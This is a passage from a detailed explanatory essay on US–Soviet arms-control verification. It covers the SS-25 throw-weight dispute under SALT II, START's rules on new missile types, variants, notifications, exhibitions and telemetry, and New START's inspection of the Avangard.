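| 20% | 1.58 | 1.00 to 2.25 |

The American claim of a 50 percent increase was therefore conclusive if the throw-weight estimate for each missile was accurate to within 10 percent. It was not conclusive if the errors could reach 20 percent, because the two missiles might then have had the same throw-weight. The threshold was an error of about 17.6 percent on each missile.

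The two estimates may have had different margins of error. If the SS-25 figure was accurate to within 10 percent but the old SS-13 figure could have been 25 percent too low, the measured ratio would have had to exceed 1.54 to settle the question. That is just above the ratio the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency claimed, so poor data on the SS-13 alone could have left the question unresolved.

This standard of proof is demanding because it assumes both estimates are as wrong as possible in opposite directions. If 20 percent was instead the typical error on each missile rather than the largest, and the errors were independent, a true increase of five percent would be measured as 50 percent or more only about one time in ten. With typical errors of ten percent, that would happen less than one time in a hundred. "Probable violation", the wording of January 1984, fairly described such evidence.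 Whether "convincing evidence" was also fair depended on error estimates that only American intelligence could see.

### Reagan gives up SALT II's limits

On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its nuclear forces on the limits in SALT I and SALT II. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, he gave the pattern of Soviet violations as the main reason, along with the growth of Soviet forces and a lack of progress at the arms talks in Geneva. He listed four violations of the Soviet commitment to SALT II. Three involved the SS-25: the missile itself, the encryption of telemetry, and the concealment of the link between missile and launcher. The fourth was the deployment of more missiles and bombers than SALT II permitted.

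The Soviet Union asked for a special session of the private commission that dealt with compliance, and the two sides met in July. The United States said it would not deploy more missiles and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, as long as the threat did not change significantly. It proposed a new arrangement of mutual restraint, which the Soviet Union declined. On 28 November, the United States exceeded one of SALT II's ceilings by deploying its 131st bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles.

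Critics of this policy thought the SS-25 was a poor reason to lose the treaty. A truck-mounted missile with a single warhead is hard to destroy and not much use for a surprise attack on silos. The Scowcroft Commission, which Reagan had appointed to study American missiles, favoured a move towards small single-warhead missiles such as the Midgetman. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1984 that the SS-25 did not threaten American security, and that without SALT II the Soviet Union could build up its forces faster than the United States.

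The administration replied that a minor violation becomes a precedent for a major one if nobody acts on it. It also predicted, in the secret directive of 1987, that the Soviet Union would soon flight-test a version of the SS-25 that could carry several warheads. According to the Federation's history, the missile did fly with four warheads at least once, and perhaps with two in 1991, but Moscow did not develop these versions further.

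The critics had the stronger argument about the SS-25 as a weapon. But the limit of one new type per side was one of the few SALT II provisions that restrained the quality of missiles. It would have been of little use if each side could also introduce any missile whose predecessor the other had failed to measure.

### The weights in START

START supplied the measurements that SALT II had lacked. Its data memorandum, which both governments signed in 1991, gave a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25. These figures and the memorandum's values for the other Soviet missiles add up to exactly 6,626.3 tonnes, the Soviet total that the Federation of American Scientists (1991) gave for September 1990.

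The SS-25's throw-weight was therefore 67 percent greater than the SS-13's. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the parties recorded throw-weight to the nearest 50 kilograms and regarded the initial values as agreed. Rounding could make the increase as low as 56 percent or as high as 78 percent.

START had its own procedures for calculating throw-weight, set out in the State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*, so its values might differ somewhat from those under SALT II's definition. But the difference would have to be very large for the Soviet claim to hold. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms to fall within five percent of the SS-13, the SS-13's throw-weight would have to be at least 952 kilograms, nearly 60 percent more than the figure Moscow signed.

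Akhromeyev was wrong, and the American estimate of 50 percent was too low. An error of about five percent on each missile, in the opposite directions from those he alleged, would explain the gap between 50 and 67 percent.

The Federation's history says that the United States accused the SS-25 of having "twice" the SS-13's throw-weight. The agency's claim in 1986 was 50 percent, and the larger figure probably reflects later data. The history itself gives the SS-25's payload as anything from 1,000 to 1,200 kilograms. By January 2005, Russia was declaring 306 deployed SS-25s with a combined throw-weight of 367.2 tonnes, according to the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005), which works out at 1,200 kilograms each. That is twice the SS-13's 600. The three figures compare different things:

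| Comparison | SS-25 relative to SS-13 |
|---|---|
| American estimate, 1986 | 50% more |
| START values, 1990 | 67% more |
| SS-25 value of 2005 against SS-13 value of 1990 | 100% more |

The 1990 comparison is the best for judging the dispute because both values come from the same document and date from soon after the dispute. The difference is far above five percent in all three comparisons.

The missile's history also makes the official explanation look weak. The SS-25 descended from a line of mobile missiles that included the SS-16 and SS-20, and it replaced the widely deployed SS-11. By September 1990, the Soviet Union had 288 SS-25s in service and only 40 SS-13s. It called the SS-13 the RT-2P and the SS-25 the RT-2PM, a difference of one letter. However, SALT II defined a new type only by physical differences, regardless of a missile's ancestry.

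The charge about the reentry vehicle has not been settled with comparable figures, because START recorded the weight of the whole payload but not the warhead's share of it. The charge no longer matters much, because the 50 percent rule applied only to existing types and the SS-25 was not one.

### Was it a breach of law?

The SS-25's throw-weight determines whether it met SALT II's definition of a new type. Even if it did, it does not follow that the Soviet Union broke a binding treaty. In its 1985 findings, the Reagan administration accused Moscow of violating a "political commitment" to observe the new-type rule, not a binding treaty.

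The administration chose the phrase deliberately. It held that a country that has signed a treaty has a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, and that this duty had applied to SALT II before 1981. From 1982, in its view, only the political commitment applied. The Soviet Union had encrypted telemetry in both periods, so the administration accused it of breaking both the legal duty and the political commitment. The SS-25 first flew in 1983, when only the political commitment applied.

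SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. The tests of 1983 to 1985 and the first deployment fell within that term. Weinberger counted 72 deployed SS-25s on 1 June 1986 and called each one a violation, but the term had ended five months earlier. Any SS-25s deployed after it ended could breach only the two governments' informal promise to keep observing the limits.

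In his defence, Reagan said that the treaty had never been ratified and would have expired anyway, and that the Soviet Union had violated it. The Federation of American Scientists had called it "a tricky business" to accuse another country of violating a treaty that one has refused to ratify. But Reagan's position was consistent, because the American promise of restraint was conditional. The United States could withdraw the promise if it concluded that Soviet restraint had ended, without proving a breach of law. Because the promise was informal, each government was free to make that judgment for itself.

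## What did START require a party to declare about a new missile?

Under START, the Soviet Union could have tested the SS-25 openly as a new missile. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, so a government with a second one had to argue that it was a version of an existing type. START generally allowed new types, but their owner had to announce them, show them to the other side and count them towards limits of 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 6,000 warheads and 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight.

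START kept a few bans, including one on new types of heavy ICBM, and this time "heavy" had an agreed meaning. The treaty's definitions, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, classed an ICBM as heavy if its launch weight exceeded 106 tonnes or its throw-weight exceeded 4,350 kilograms. START's bans also applied to producing a weapon, whereas SALT II's had applied to developing one. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, also available from the Federation, explains that a ban on production is easier to verify than a ban on development.

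Because of the change of principle, a party could gain under START by calling an old missile new, whereas under SALT II it gained by calling a new missile old. START counted each missile of an existing type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and a party could not flight-test it with more reentry vehicles than that. A new type got its own number. A party could therefore put three warheads on a single-warhead missile if the result qualified as a new type, so the definition had to stop parties from claiming a new type too easily.

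### Two definitions compared

Under either treaty, one sufficient difference made a missile a new type.

| Feature | New type under SALT II | New type under START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change |
| Propellant, liquid or solid | A change in any stage | A change in any stage |
| Launch weight | Differs by more than 5% | Differs by 10% or more |
| Length | Whole missile differs by more than 5% | Missile without its front section, or first stage alone, differs by 10% or more |
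| Diameter | Largest diameter differs by more than 5% | First-stage diameter differs by 5% or more |
| Throw-weight | Differs by more than 5% | Rises by 21% or more, and first-stage length changes by 5% or more |
| Missiles to compare it with | Those flown by 1 May 1979 | Every type declared earlier |

The front section of a missile holds the reentry vehicles. It did not count toward the missile's length, so a party could not create a new type by fitting a longer front section.

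The thresholds for weight and length were twice those in SALT II. According to the American commentary, the negotiators wanted a new type to require "significant effort, including engineering development and flight-testing". They also wanted new types to differ enough from old ones that each side could verify and count them.

This aim explains why a change in throw-weight was no longer enough. Throw-weight is one of the easiest features of a missile to change. If a 45-tonne missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, adding 210 kilograms to the payload raises its throw-weight by 21 percent but its launch weight by less than half a percent. The owner need not alter the rocket, which can carry a heavier payload over a shorter distance. START therefore required the owner to demonstrate the higher throw-weight to a specified range and to change the length of the first stage. Lengthening an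 8-metre first stage by five percent adds 40 centimetres of motor, which takes real design work. The owner also had to measure both changes against the same older type.

As a result, a missile could gain a great deal of throw-weight and still count as its old type. The SS-25's 67 percent gain over the SS-13 would not have made it a new type under START unless its first stage had also changed enough or it had met one of the other tests. But this mattered less than it would have under SALT II, because START limited total throw-weight and the owner's declared figures would include the heavier payload.

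### How to measure a stage

The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex J. Other Requirements* gives the measurement rules that both sides needed to share for the five percent test to be useful. For new-type purposes, the length of a solid-fuel first stage was the length of its motor case, excluding the nozzle. The length of a liquid-fuel stage was the distance from one end of the propellant tanks to the other. An owner therefore could not pass the test by lengthening the nozzle or the section connecting two stages. The diameter was measured at the stage's widest point, not counting parts that stuck out. Dimensions below two metres were rounded to the nearest centimetre, and longer ones to the nearest ten centimetres.

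The coarser rounding could affect a close case. If an owner recorded first-stage lengths of 8.0 and 8.4 metres, a difference of exactly five percent, the true difference could be anywhere from 3.7 percent (8.05 and 8.35 metres) to 6.3 percent (7.95 and 8.45 metres). Rounding affected diameters much less. On a stage 1.80 metres wide, five percent is nine centimetres, and rounding could shift the difference by at most one centimetre.

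Under SALT II, neither side could weigh the other's missiles. Under START, if one party declared a new type on the basis of launch weight, the other had the right to weigh both the new missile and the old one, or to determine their weights by another agreed method. The treaty left the procedure to its consultative body, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. The commission later settled it in its Agreement 38, according to a US Department of Defense list.

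### Comparison with every declared type

A new missile had to differ from each type its owner had already declared, though not always in the same way. For example, it could differ from one type in the number of stages, from another in propellant and from a third in diameter. Land-based and submarine-launched missiles were compared separately.

This rule prevented two kinds of evasion. In the first, which SALT II's fixed baseline had also blocked, an owner makes a series of changes that are each too small to count. Suppose a missile of a declared type weighs 40 tonnes and its owner makes it nine percent heavier three times:

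| Version | Launch weight | Change from previous version | Change from declared type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared type | 40.0 t | | |
| First change | 43.6 t | 9% | 9.0% |
| Second change | 47.5 t | 9% | 18.8% |
| Third change | 51.8 t | 9% | 29.5% |

The missile becomes new at the second change only if it is measured against the declared type's original values. Since the parties recorded data separately for each changed version, an owner might have tried to measure from the latest version instead, which would have defeated the purpose of the ten percent limit.

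The second evasion, the opposite of the first, is to pass off an existing type as new. Suppose the owner has declared one type at 40 tonnes and later another at 45, and now builds a missile of 40.5 tonnes that otherwise matches the first. It is ten percent lighter than the second type, so it would count as new if it were compared only with the owner's most recent missile. But it does not qualify, because it is almost identical to the first type.

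Putting an existing type of ICBM in a submarine would not make it a new type either. Every missile of that type would then count as both land-based and submarine-launched, with the same number of warheads as before.

### Variants had to be declared too

Under SALT II, an owner did not have to tell anyone about changes to a missile that stayed within the five percent threshold for a new type. START closed much of this gap by creating a formal category, the variant, for changes too small to make a new type. The owner had to declare a variant if a dimension differed by more than three percent from that of another missile of the same type, and could choose to declare one for a smaller difference.

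The hypothetical missile that failed SALT II's throw-weight test was also 3.9 percent longer. Under START, it would have remained in the old type, but its owner would have had to declare it as a variant if its length without the front section had also increased by 3.9 percent. The owner had five days to give notice of a new variant and had to exhibit it between 15 and 30 days after that.

### From the factory to the twentieth flight

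A new missile usually began as a prototype. Under START, a missile of a new type was a prototype if no more than 20 had been flight-tested, no launchers for it had been deployed, and no warheads or throw-weight had yet been attributed to it. According to the American commentary, both governments wanted to be able to alter or cancel a missile before it counted towards the limits. The US Small ICBM, or Midgetman, was a prototype when the two presidents signed the treaty.

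The definition of a prototype capped the number of test flights but not the number of missiles built, so a government could have built a reserve of prototypes outside the treaty's limits. To make such a reserve harder to use, the treaty barred prototypes from submarine bases and from the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases.

Prototypes did not count, but they were not secret from the other side. The full set of deadlines is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notifications*. For a new ICBM, the main ones were:

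| Event | Deadline for notice | What the owner had to report |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype leaves the factory | At least 48 hours before | Length and diameter of the missile and its first stage, launch weight, calculated throw-weight at 11,000 km, name and location of the factory |
| First flight from a mobile launcher, eighth flight from a fixed one, or twentieth prototype leaves the factory, whichever is earliest | Within 5 days | Whether the missile is for mobile launchers |
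| Eighth flight test | At least 7 days before | Greatest throw-weight in the first seven flights, and calculated throw-weights at five distances |
| Flight tests to confirm throw-weight | At least 45 days before each | Missile type, planned date, launch and impact areas |
| End of prototype status | See below | Technical data for the memorandum, and the date and place of the exhibition |
| Missile begins to count towards the limits | Within 5 days | Throw-weight that counts, and the date of the flight that demonstrated it |

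Production at a factory that the owner had not declared before required a separate notice 90 days before the first missile left.

The first notice was a big change from SALT II, under which a government learned of a new missile when it flew. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, the early data would help the other side tell the prototype from existing missiles and prepare to observe it as it left the factory. The 48 hours' notice was short, but long enough for analysts to learn where to look.

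The notice before the eighth flight had to give throw-weights at distances from 8,000 to 12,000 kilometres, since a missile can carry less the farther it has to fly. It also had to give some of the assumptions behind the calculation, including how much propellant would remain unused in each stage. The owner then had to announce two test flights in advance so that the other side could check the declared figures. START also largely banned encrypting telemetry and required the parties to exchange recordings of it, which made this check much more useful.

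Prototype status ended with a further notice. The owner had to send it by the earliest of three dates: five days after the twentieth flight test, five days after declaring that the missile now counted, or 30 days before the first deployment. If the twentieth flight takes place on 1 March and the owner plans to deploy the missile in June, the notice is due by 6 March. If the owner sends it that day, the exhibition must take place between 21 March and 5 April. If the owner is instead ready to deploy on 1 February, after only 15 flights, the notice is due by 2 January.

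If a party stopped developing a new missile, it also had to report this and say how many prototypes existed. For mobile missiles, it had to say where it would eliminate them.

### How many warheads did it count for?

For an existing type, the number of warheads was the one in the data memorandum. For a new type, it was normally the largest number of reentry vehicles that the missile had carried in a flight test. But START also set a minimum, in case an owner tested a big missile with only one small reentry vehicle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* gives the rule:

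minimum number = largest whole number below (40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested)

For example, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 150 kilograms would count as carrying at least three warheads, because 40 percent of the throw-weight is 480 kilograms, and 480 ÷ 150 = 3.2. It would count as three even if the owner had tested it with only one, but as four if the owner had tested it with four. Fifty such missiles, counted at three warheads each, would use up 50 of the 1,600 missiles and bombers allowed, 150 of the 6,000 warheads and 60 of the 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight.

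This rule dealt with the same danger as SALT II's requirement that a single reentry vehicle weigh at least half the throw-weight, but it was more lenient. START counted a new missile with one reentry vehicle as a single warhead unless the vehicle weighed less than a fifth of the throw-weight. A lighter vehicle raised the missile's warhead count, whereas failing SALT II's requirement was a violation. The SS-25's reentry vehicle, which American intelligence reportedly estimated at 40 to 50 percent of the throw-weight, would have met START's threshold.

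START made an exception for missiles that carried several reentry vehicles in a "fundamentally new" kind of payload. The negotiators did not define that phrase, but they listed familiar designs that did not qualify, required that the other side be able to verify the novelty by its own technical means, and left the commission to decide whether the 40 percent rule applied.

The throw-weight figure also applied to every deployed missile of the type. If a later test flight demonstrated a higher figure, the owner had five days to report it, and it then replaced the old figure for all of them. If one of the fifty missiles demonstrated 1,300 kilograms, the owner's total throw-weight would rise by five tonnes, even though the other 49 had not changed.

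### What went into the data memorandum

START's data memorandum recorded the number and location of each side's missiles, launchers and bombers, base by base. One annex listed the technical characteristics of the missiles, with separate figures for each variant. The parties also exchanged photographs of every type and variant. Each photograph had to be taken on black-and-white film, printed at 18 by 24 centimetres or larger, and include a measuring gauge, normally marked in half-metre sections. An analyst could estimate dimensions directly from the photograph and compare them with the declared figures.

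According to the Federation of American Scientists edition of the American commentary, signing the memorandum did not mean that a party agreed with the other side's figures unless the text specifically said so. Otherwise, if a government questioned a figure years later, the other side could have replied that the government had already accepted it. The main exceptions were the initial warhead numbers and throw-weights, because the treaty's limits depended on them.

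Each party had to provide a complete set of updated data within 30 days of the end of each six-month period. The treaty entered into force in December 1994, so the first period ran from January to June 1995. Between these updates, a party had to report each change within five days. One notice per event was enough, even if the event changed entries in several parts of the memorandum. By 1 February of each year, the parties also told each other how many weapons of each type they planned to have at the end of that year. These plans were not binding, but a party that expected to exceed its planned number had to give 30 days' notice.

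The other government received a lot of information, but the public got less. Neither side could publish geographic coordinates or site diagrams of the other's facilities without the other's consent. Under detailed rules the commission added later, a government could publish the information in notices about prototypes, new types and throw-weights three months after the activity ended, but it could not quote the other side's original text. Information from flight-test notices and the serial data that identified individual mobile missiles stayed confidential. Governments could still share confidential data with officials who needed it for their treaty work.

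The parties disclosed what they needed to apply the treaty's limits and withheld much of the rest. The data categories had no entry for a missile's accuracy or the explosive power of its warheads, both of which a military planner would want to know.

### The Topol-M

Russia first flew the Topol-M, its replacement for the SS-25, on 20 December 1994, about two weeks after START entered into force. Americans call it the SS-27, which suggests a separate missile, but Russia declared it as the "RS-12M Variant 2". RS-12M was the SS-25's name in treaty documents, so the designation presented the Topol-M as a modified SS-25 rather than a new type.

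The figures usually given for the two missiles support this:

| Feature | SS-25 | Topol-M | Difference | Needed for a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and propellant | 3, solid | 3, solid | None | Any change |
| Launch weight | 45.1 t | 47.1 t | +4.4% | 10% |
| First-stage length | 8.1 m | 8.0 m | −1.2% | 10%, or 5% with the rise in throw-weight |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% | 5% |
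| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% | 21%, with the change in first-stage length |

The length without the front section also changed by well under ten percent. On these figures, the Topol-M met none of the criteria for a new type. Its throw-weight was within one percentage point of the threshold, but another 10 kilograms would not have made it a new type, because the first stage was almost the same length as before. Its diameter had increased by more than three percent, so Russia had to declare the missile as a variant.

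The Topol-M's diameter came closest to the threshold for a new type, and three more centimetres would have been enough to reach it. Some reference works give the diameter as 1.95 metres, more than eight percent above the SS-25's, so outsiders who relied on published figures could have concluded that the missile was a new type. Under START, the United States did not have to rely on those figures, because Russia had to declare the dimensions and exhibit the variant for measurement.

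The classification may also explain why Russia declared a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms for each SS-25 in 2005, when the Soviet Union had declared 1,000 in 1990. If the Topol-M was a variant of the same type, its higher throw-weight would have applied to the older missiles too, even if no one had altered them.

More importantly, the SS-25 counted as carrying one warhead, and the Topol-M, as a variant, inherited that number. Russia therefore could not flight-test the Topol-M with more than one reentry vehicle. The same limit would have applied to the RS-24, a closely related missile with several warheads, if it belonged to the same type.

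## What was shown at an exhibition, and what did it prove?

Article XI of START required each party to exhibit a missile of every type and variant. According to the State Department's *START Treaty*, these technical characteristics exhibitions let the other side confirm that the missile matched its declared data. For example, Russia declared that the Topol-M was 1.86 metres wide, and American inspectors had the right to check this with a tape measure. START also required distinguishability exhibitions, at which an owner showed how to tell similar weapons apart. These mainly concerned bombers, because the same aircraft could carry either long-range nuclear cruise missiles or other weapons.

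### Measuring the old missiles

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the two governments agreed to exhibit their existing weapons within 240 days of signing START, or by late March 1992. They had to exhibit any they had missed within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force in December 1994.

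These exhibitions covered the SS-13, which the United States had known too little about during the SS-25 dispute. The State Department's *Procedures for Confirming the Dimensions of ICBMs and SLBMs* let the Soviet Union show it in two pieces, with the first stage separate and the upper two stages joined. The United States also had to show its MX missile only in separate stages. American inspectors could measure the SS-13, but those measurements would not have settled the SS-25 dispute, which was about throw-weight.

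### A new variant, step by step

Suppose a country creates a new variant of a missile on 1 June. The State Department's *Inspection Protocol* and the treaty's notification rules lead to the following sequence:

1. The owner gives notice by 6 June, naming the place and date of the exhibition. The owner chooses the place.
2. Within 48 hours of the notice, the owner sends photographs of the variant through diplomatic channels.
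3. If notice went out on 6 June, the exhibition takes place between 21 June and 6 July. For an exhibition on 25 June, the inspectors arrive in the country between 22 and 24 June.
4. At the site, an escort tells the inspectors how many items of each type and variant they will see. The escort also points out any external differences in photographs, slides or drawings.
5. The owner displays the assembled missile, a separate first stage and, if the missile has one, its launch canister (the tube that stores the missile and from which it is fired). The canister may be empty.
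6. The escort points out where the owner took its own measurements, and the inspectors may measure at the same places. They can confirm the length and diameter of the first stage and of the whole missile. They can also confirm the diameter of an upper stage if it differs from the first stage's.
7. If the inspectors ask, the escort takes three photographs of each item with the owner's camera. If something is ambiguous, the escort can take more with the inspectors' camera. The inspectors' measurements go on record.

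The owner controlled much of this, including which missile the inspectors saw. But the measurement rules in the data memorandum fixed the end points of each length, so the escort could not choose where to measure.

The rules were stricter if the owner claimed that a missile was a new type, a claim that could entitle it to more warheads per missile. For a solid-fuel missile, the separate first stage had to contain its propellant. The assembled missile could be an inert model, unless the owner based its claim on the missile's length. That exception probably discouraged owners from building a longer empty casing just for the exhibition. An owner whose claim rested on the length of the first stage also had to show the first stages of the relevant older types, unless inspectors had already confirmed their lengths.

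### How the measurements guided later inspections

At a later inspection, the other side's inspectors might find a missile in the open or a closed crate that could contain one. If the missile was visible, they could measure it at the points used for its declared dimensions, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. An American team carried five 30-metre tapes and ten 3-metre tapes for these measurements, according to the State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

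For closed containers, the treaty used a reference cylinder based on the missile's first stage. Inspectors had reason to look inside a container only if it could hold the cylinder. The State Department's *Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* gives a cylinder 7.4 metres long and 1.80 metres wide for the SS-25, and one 6.9 metres long and 1.86 metres wide for the Topol-M. Measurements from the exhibitions were to confirm these figures. A crate with an internal length of 7.1 metres would be too short for the SS-25's cylinder, but could hold the Topol-M's if it was wide enough. The commission therefore gave inspectors a reason to look inside shorter crates when it added the Topol-M to the list.

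The two cylinders also cast doubt on the usual comparison of the missiles. On the published figures, the Topol-M's first stage is only about one percent shorter than the SS-25's, but its cylinder is nearly seven percent shorter. The cylinder's length excludes the nozzle, as START's new-type test did. If that test used the cylinder's length, the Topol-M had already met the five percent length condition that went with the throw-weight test, and another 10 kilograms of throw-weight would have made it a new type.

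### The SS-24's first stage

The Soviet Union built the SS-24 missile in silo and rail versions at a factory in Pavlograd that belonged to independent Ukraine after 1991. On 14 October 1993, the United States and the four former Soviet republics that had taken on START's obligations signed terms for exhibiting the silo version's first stage there.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement Number 15* gave American inspectors the right to view and measure the stage to confirm that it was the one Ukraine said it was. They could also measure it from the nozzle's lower edge to the top of the motor case. Ukraine was to charge the United States $60,000 for the exhibition.

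The purpose was to set a size that monitors at missile factories would use to decide what to examine. The parties agreed to use the length of the silo or rail version, whichever was shorter. This favoured the monitors, since a longer figure could have let the shorter stage leave the factory in a container they had no right to examine.

The agreement could not take effect before START did, and the exhibition was due within 30 days after that, so the deadline fell in January 1995 at the earliest. The treaty's list of sizes gives the SS-24 as 8.2 metres long and 2.3 metres wide. The Topol-M figures that the commission added to the list have footnotes, but the SS-24 figures do not, which suggests that the exhibition did not change them. Neither document records the exhibition's date or measurements, so this is only indirect evidence of the result.

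### Telling similar weapons apart

Identifying bombers correctly mattered because, under START, each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, while a bomber equipped for other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead. If 50 bombers of the first kind had been counted as the second, the American total would have been 450 warheads too low.

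At a distinguishability exhibition, the owner showed one aircraft of each relevant category and variant and pointed out the differences. It also had to show the greatest number of cruise missiles each type could carry, because START allowed at most 20 on an American bomber and 16 on a Soviet one.

The owner chose the distinguishing features, but the Federation of American Scientists explains that the items had to differ in function, so a coat of paint was not enough. If the functional difference was not visible from outside, the owner had to add an external one. For example, a bomber might lack the internal equipment for launching cruise missiles and have a differently shaped panel on its body so that inspectors could recognise it. Inspectors had to be able to see the external difference, but it did not have to be visible to satellites.

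START applied the same idea to mobile missiles. If a new missile was small enough to fit inside an older type's launch canister, either side could ask for a more demanding exhibition. The owner had to display the new missile near the canisters and launchers of all its earlier mobile types. It also had to show that the new canister could not launch any of the old missiles, and that the old canisters could not launch the new one. If the inspectors were not satisfied, their government could take the matter to the commission.

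### What a tape measure could not show

Two missiles with the same length and diameter can have different throw-weights, for example because one has lighter casings or better propellant. Measuring a missile on the ground also could not show how far or how accurately it would fly.

Weighing the missile would have helped establish its launch weight, but the other side had an automatic right to weigh it only when the owner claimed it was a new type because of its launch weight. If a party suspected that a new missile exceeded the 106-tonne threshold for a heavy ICBM, it could raise the matter in the commission, which might agree to have the missile weighed.

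The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 38* later added a paragraph to the Inspection Protocol that contained no weighing method, but gave the parties one year to agree on one after either side proposed it. Even an exact launch weight would have been little help in determining throw-weight, because the payload is such a small part of the missile's weight.

START determined a new missile's throw-weight from its flights. The State Department's *Throw-weight Protocol* required a new ICBM's flights to demonstrate at least the throw-weight it was calculated to be able to deliver to 11,000 kilometres. This prevented an owner from testing a powerful missile only with a light payload and declaring a low throw-weight.

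The first seven flights normally did not count, which gave designers some freedom to experiment. But an early flight did count if its throw-weight exceeded the highest throw-weight from the later flights by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less. If the highest later throw-weight was 1,000 kilograms, an early flight would count only if it exceeded 1,200 kilograms.

### Telemetry that the other side could read

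The other side could check these flights only if it could read the missile's telemetry. SALT II had banned encryption only when it impeded verification, and START replaced this with a general ban. The owner had to broadcast all telemetry from each test flight and could not jam the signal or send it in a narrow beam. It also could not avoid broadcasting data by recording them on board for later recovery, which the treaty called encapsulation.

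Each party could make up to eleven exceptions a year, each allowing it to encrypt or encapsulate the data from one flight test. No more than four of these could be used on any one type of missile that had flown with a device for releasing its reentry vehicles. A flight that used both methods counted as two exceptions. If a country tested a new missile with such a device 20 times over two treaty years, it could encrypt the data from eight flights, but it could not encapsulate any and would have to leave the data from the other twelve readable. If it used both methods each time, it could hide data from only four flights.

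After each flight, the owner also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and the data needed to interpret them, so the other side did not have to depend on what its own ships and listening posts picked up. The owner still decided which measurements to make, but the data supplied with the tapes had to include information about the missile's acceleration.

Acceleration data could help an analyst calculate a missile's payload without knowing its thrust. In a simplified example, a missile's last stage produces constant thrust, and its acceleration rises from 20 to 50 metres per second squared as it burns 3,000 kilograms of propellant. Because the thrust is constant, the mass at the end must be 20/50, or 40 percent, of the mass at the start. The propellant is the other 60 percent, so the starting mass is 5,000 kilograms and 2,000 kilograms remain. If the empty stage weighs 900 kilograms, the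 payload weighs 1,100.

A tape was useless without a machine to play it, so the parties also had to demonstrate their tapes and playback equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the demonstration had to be thorough enough for the other side to understand everything required to play the tapes. It included a sample table of acceleration data. At least eight of the 55 commission agreements on the US Department of Defense list concern telemetry, its tapes or the playback equipment, so making the exchange work evidently took a lot of effort.

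### New START and the Avangard

New START greatly reduced the exchange of telemetry. Each year the parties exchanged data on an equal number of launches, up to five each. The launching country chose which ones, so it could leave out the tests that most interested the other side. The treaty depended less on flight data than START had, because it did not limit throw-weight and it counted the actual warheads on deployed missiles.

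Exhibitions continued under New START. According to a timetable in Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security New START*, each side had 60 days from the treaty's entry into force in February 2011 to exhibit any weapon it had not shown under START. For Russia, this included the RS-24, the multiple-warhead relative of the Topol-M.

In November 2019, Russia showed American inspectors the Avangard, a vehicle that glides and manoeuvres towards its target after an ICBM has carried it to high speed. The Americans arrived on 24 November, and the Russian defence ministry announced the inspection two days later, according to TWZ's *U.S. Inspectors Have Examined Russia's Imminently Operational Hypersonic Missile* (2019). According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a website that follows the country's arsenal, Russia said it held the exhibition "to maintain viability" of the treaty. The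 same site reported on 27 December that the Avangard had begun combat duty.

The inspection in Russia gave the United States a close look at Avangard about a month before Russia deployed it. The glider was carried by the SS-19, a type of missile American inspectors already knew. But they could not tell from looking at the system how sharply the glider turned or how accurate it was. Flight data might have helped, but New START did not require Russia to choose an Avangard test for the telemetry exchange.

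### One missile and the rest of the force

A missile that matched its declared dimensions at an exhibition proved only that the owner had one such missile. The owner chose which missile to exhibit, so even a perfect match did not prove that the missiles in the field were the same.

START relied on other inspections to close this gap. Inspectors could visit declared sites to check the number and type of weapons, and certain other sites to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles. Each side could make up to 15 visits a year across these two categories. It could also make ten inspections a year to check that a deployed missile carried no more reentry vehicles than the number of warheads attributed to it. Monitors watched the factories that made mobile missiles, and each mobile missile had a unique identifier.

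After the treaty entered into force, a separate set of baseline exhibitions covered every bomber that its owner had converted to non-nuclear use, rather than a single example. This was practical for a small number of aircraft but would have been much harder for hundreds of missiles in silos and canisters.

Checking a sample can miss a small number of altered missiles. Suppose a country has 300 missiles of one type and has secretly altered 30 of them. If inspectors could measure ten at random, they would have about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one that was altered. With only three altered, the chance would be about one in ten. Real inspections were more restricted. According to the US Department of Defense, the United States adopted a policy of measuring just one SS-25 canister on a road-mobile launcher each year. An altered missile might also fit inside an unchanged canister.

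## How were disputes handled, and how did they end?

Satellite photographs and inspections can raise doubts about a weapon, but they can't settle disputes over what a treaty requires. SALT, START and New START each left those disputes to a standing commission made up only of the parties' representatives. None of these commissions could issue a ruling that bound a party without its consent.

| | SALT | START | New START |
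|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Standing Consultative Commission | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |
| Task in a dispute | Consider compliance questions and ambiguous situations | Resolve compliance questions | Resolve compliance questions |
| Other tasks | Dismantling procedures, possible amendments | Practical improvements, questions about new kinds of arms | Practical improvements, questions about new kinds of arms |
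| Meetings | At least two a year, and more if either side asked | When a party asked | At least two a year, unless the parties agreed otherwise |
| Confidentiality | Private unless both commissioners agreed to publish | Private, though the parties published many agreements | Private unless both parties agreed otherwise |
| Who had to agree | Both parties | All parties, five after the Soviet Union broke up | Both parties |

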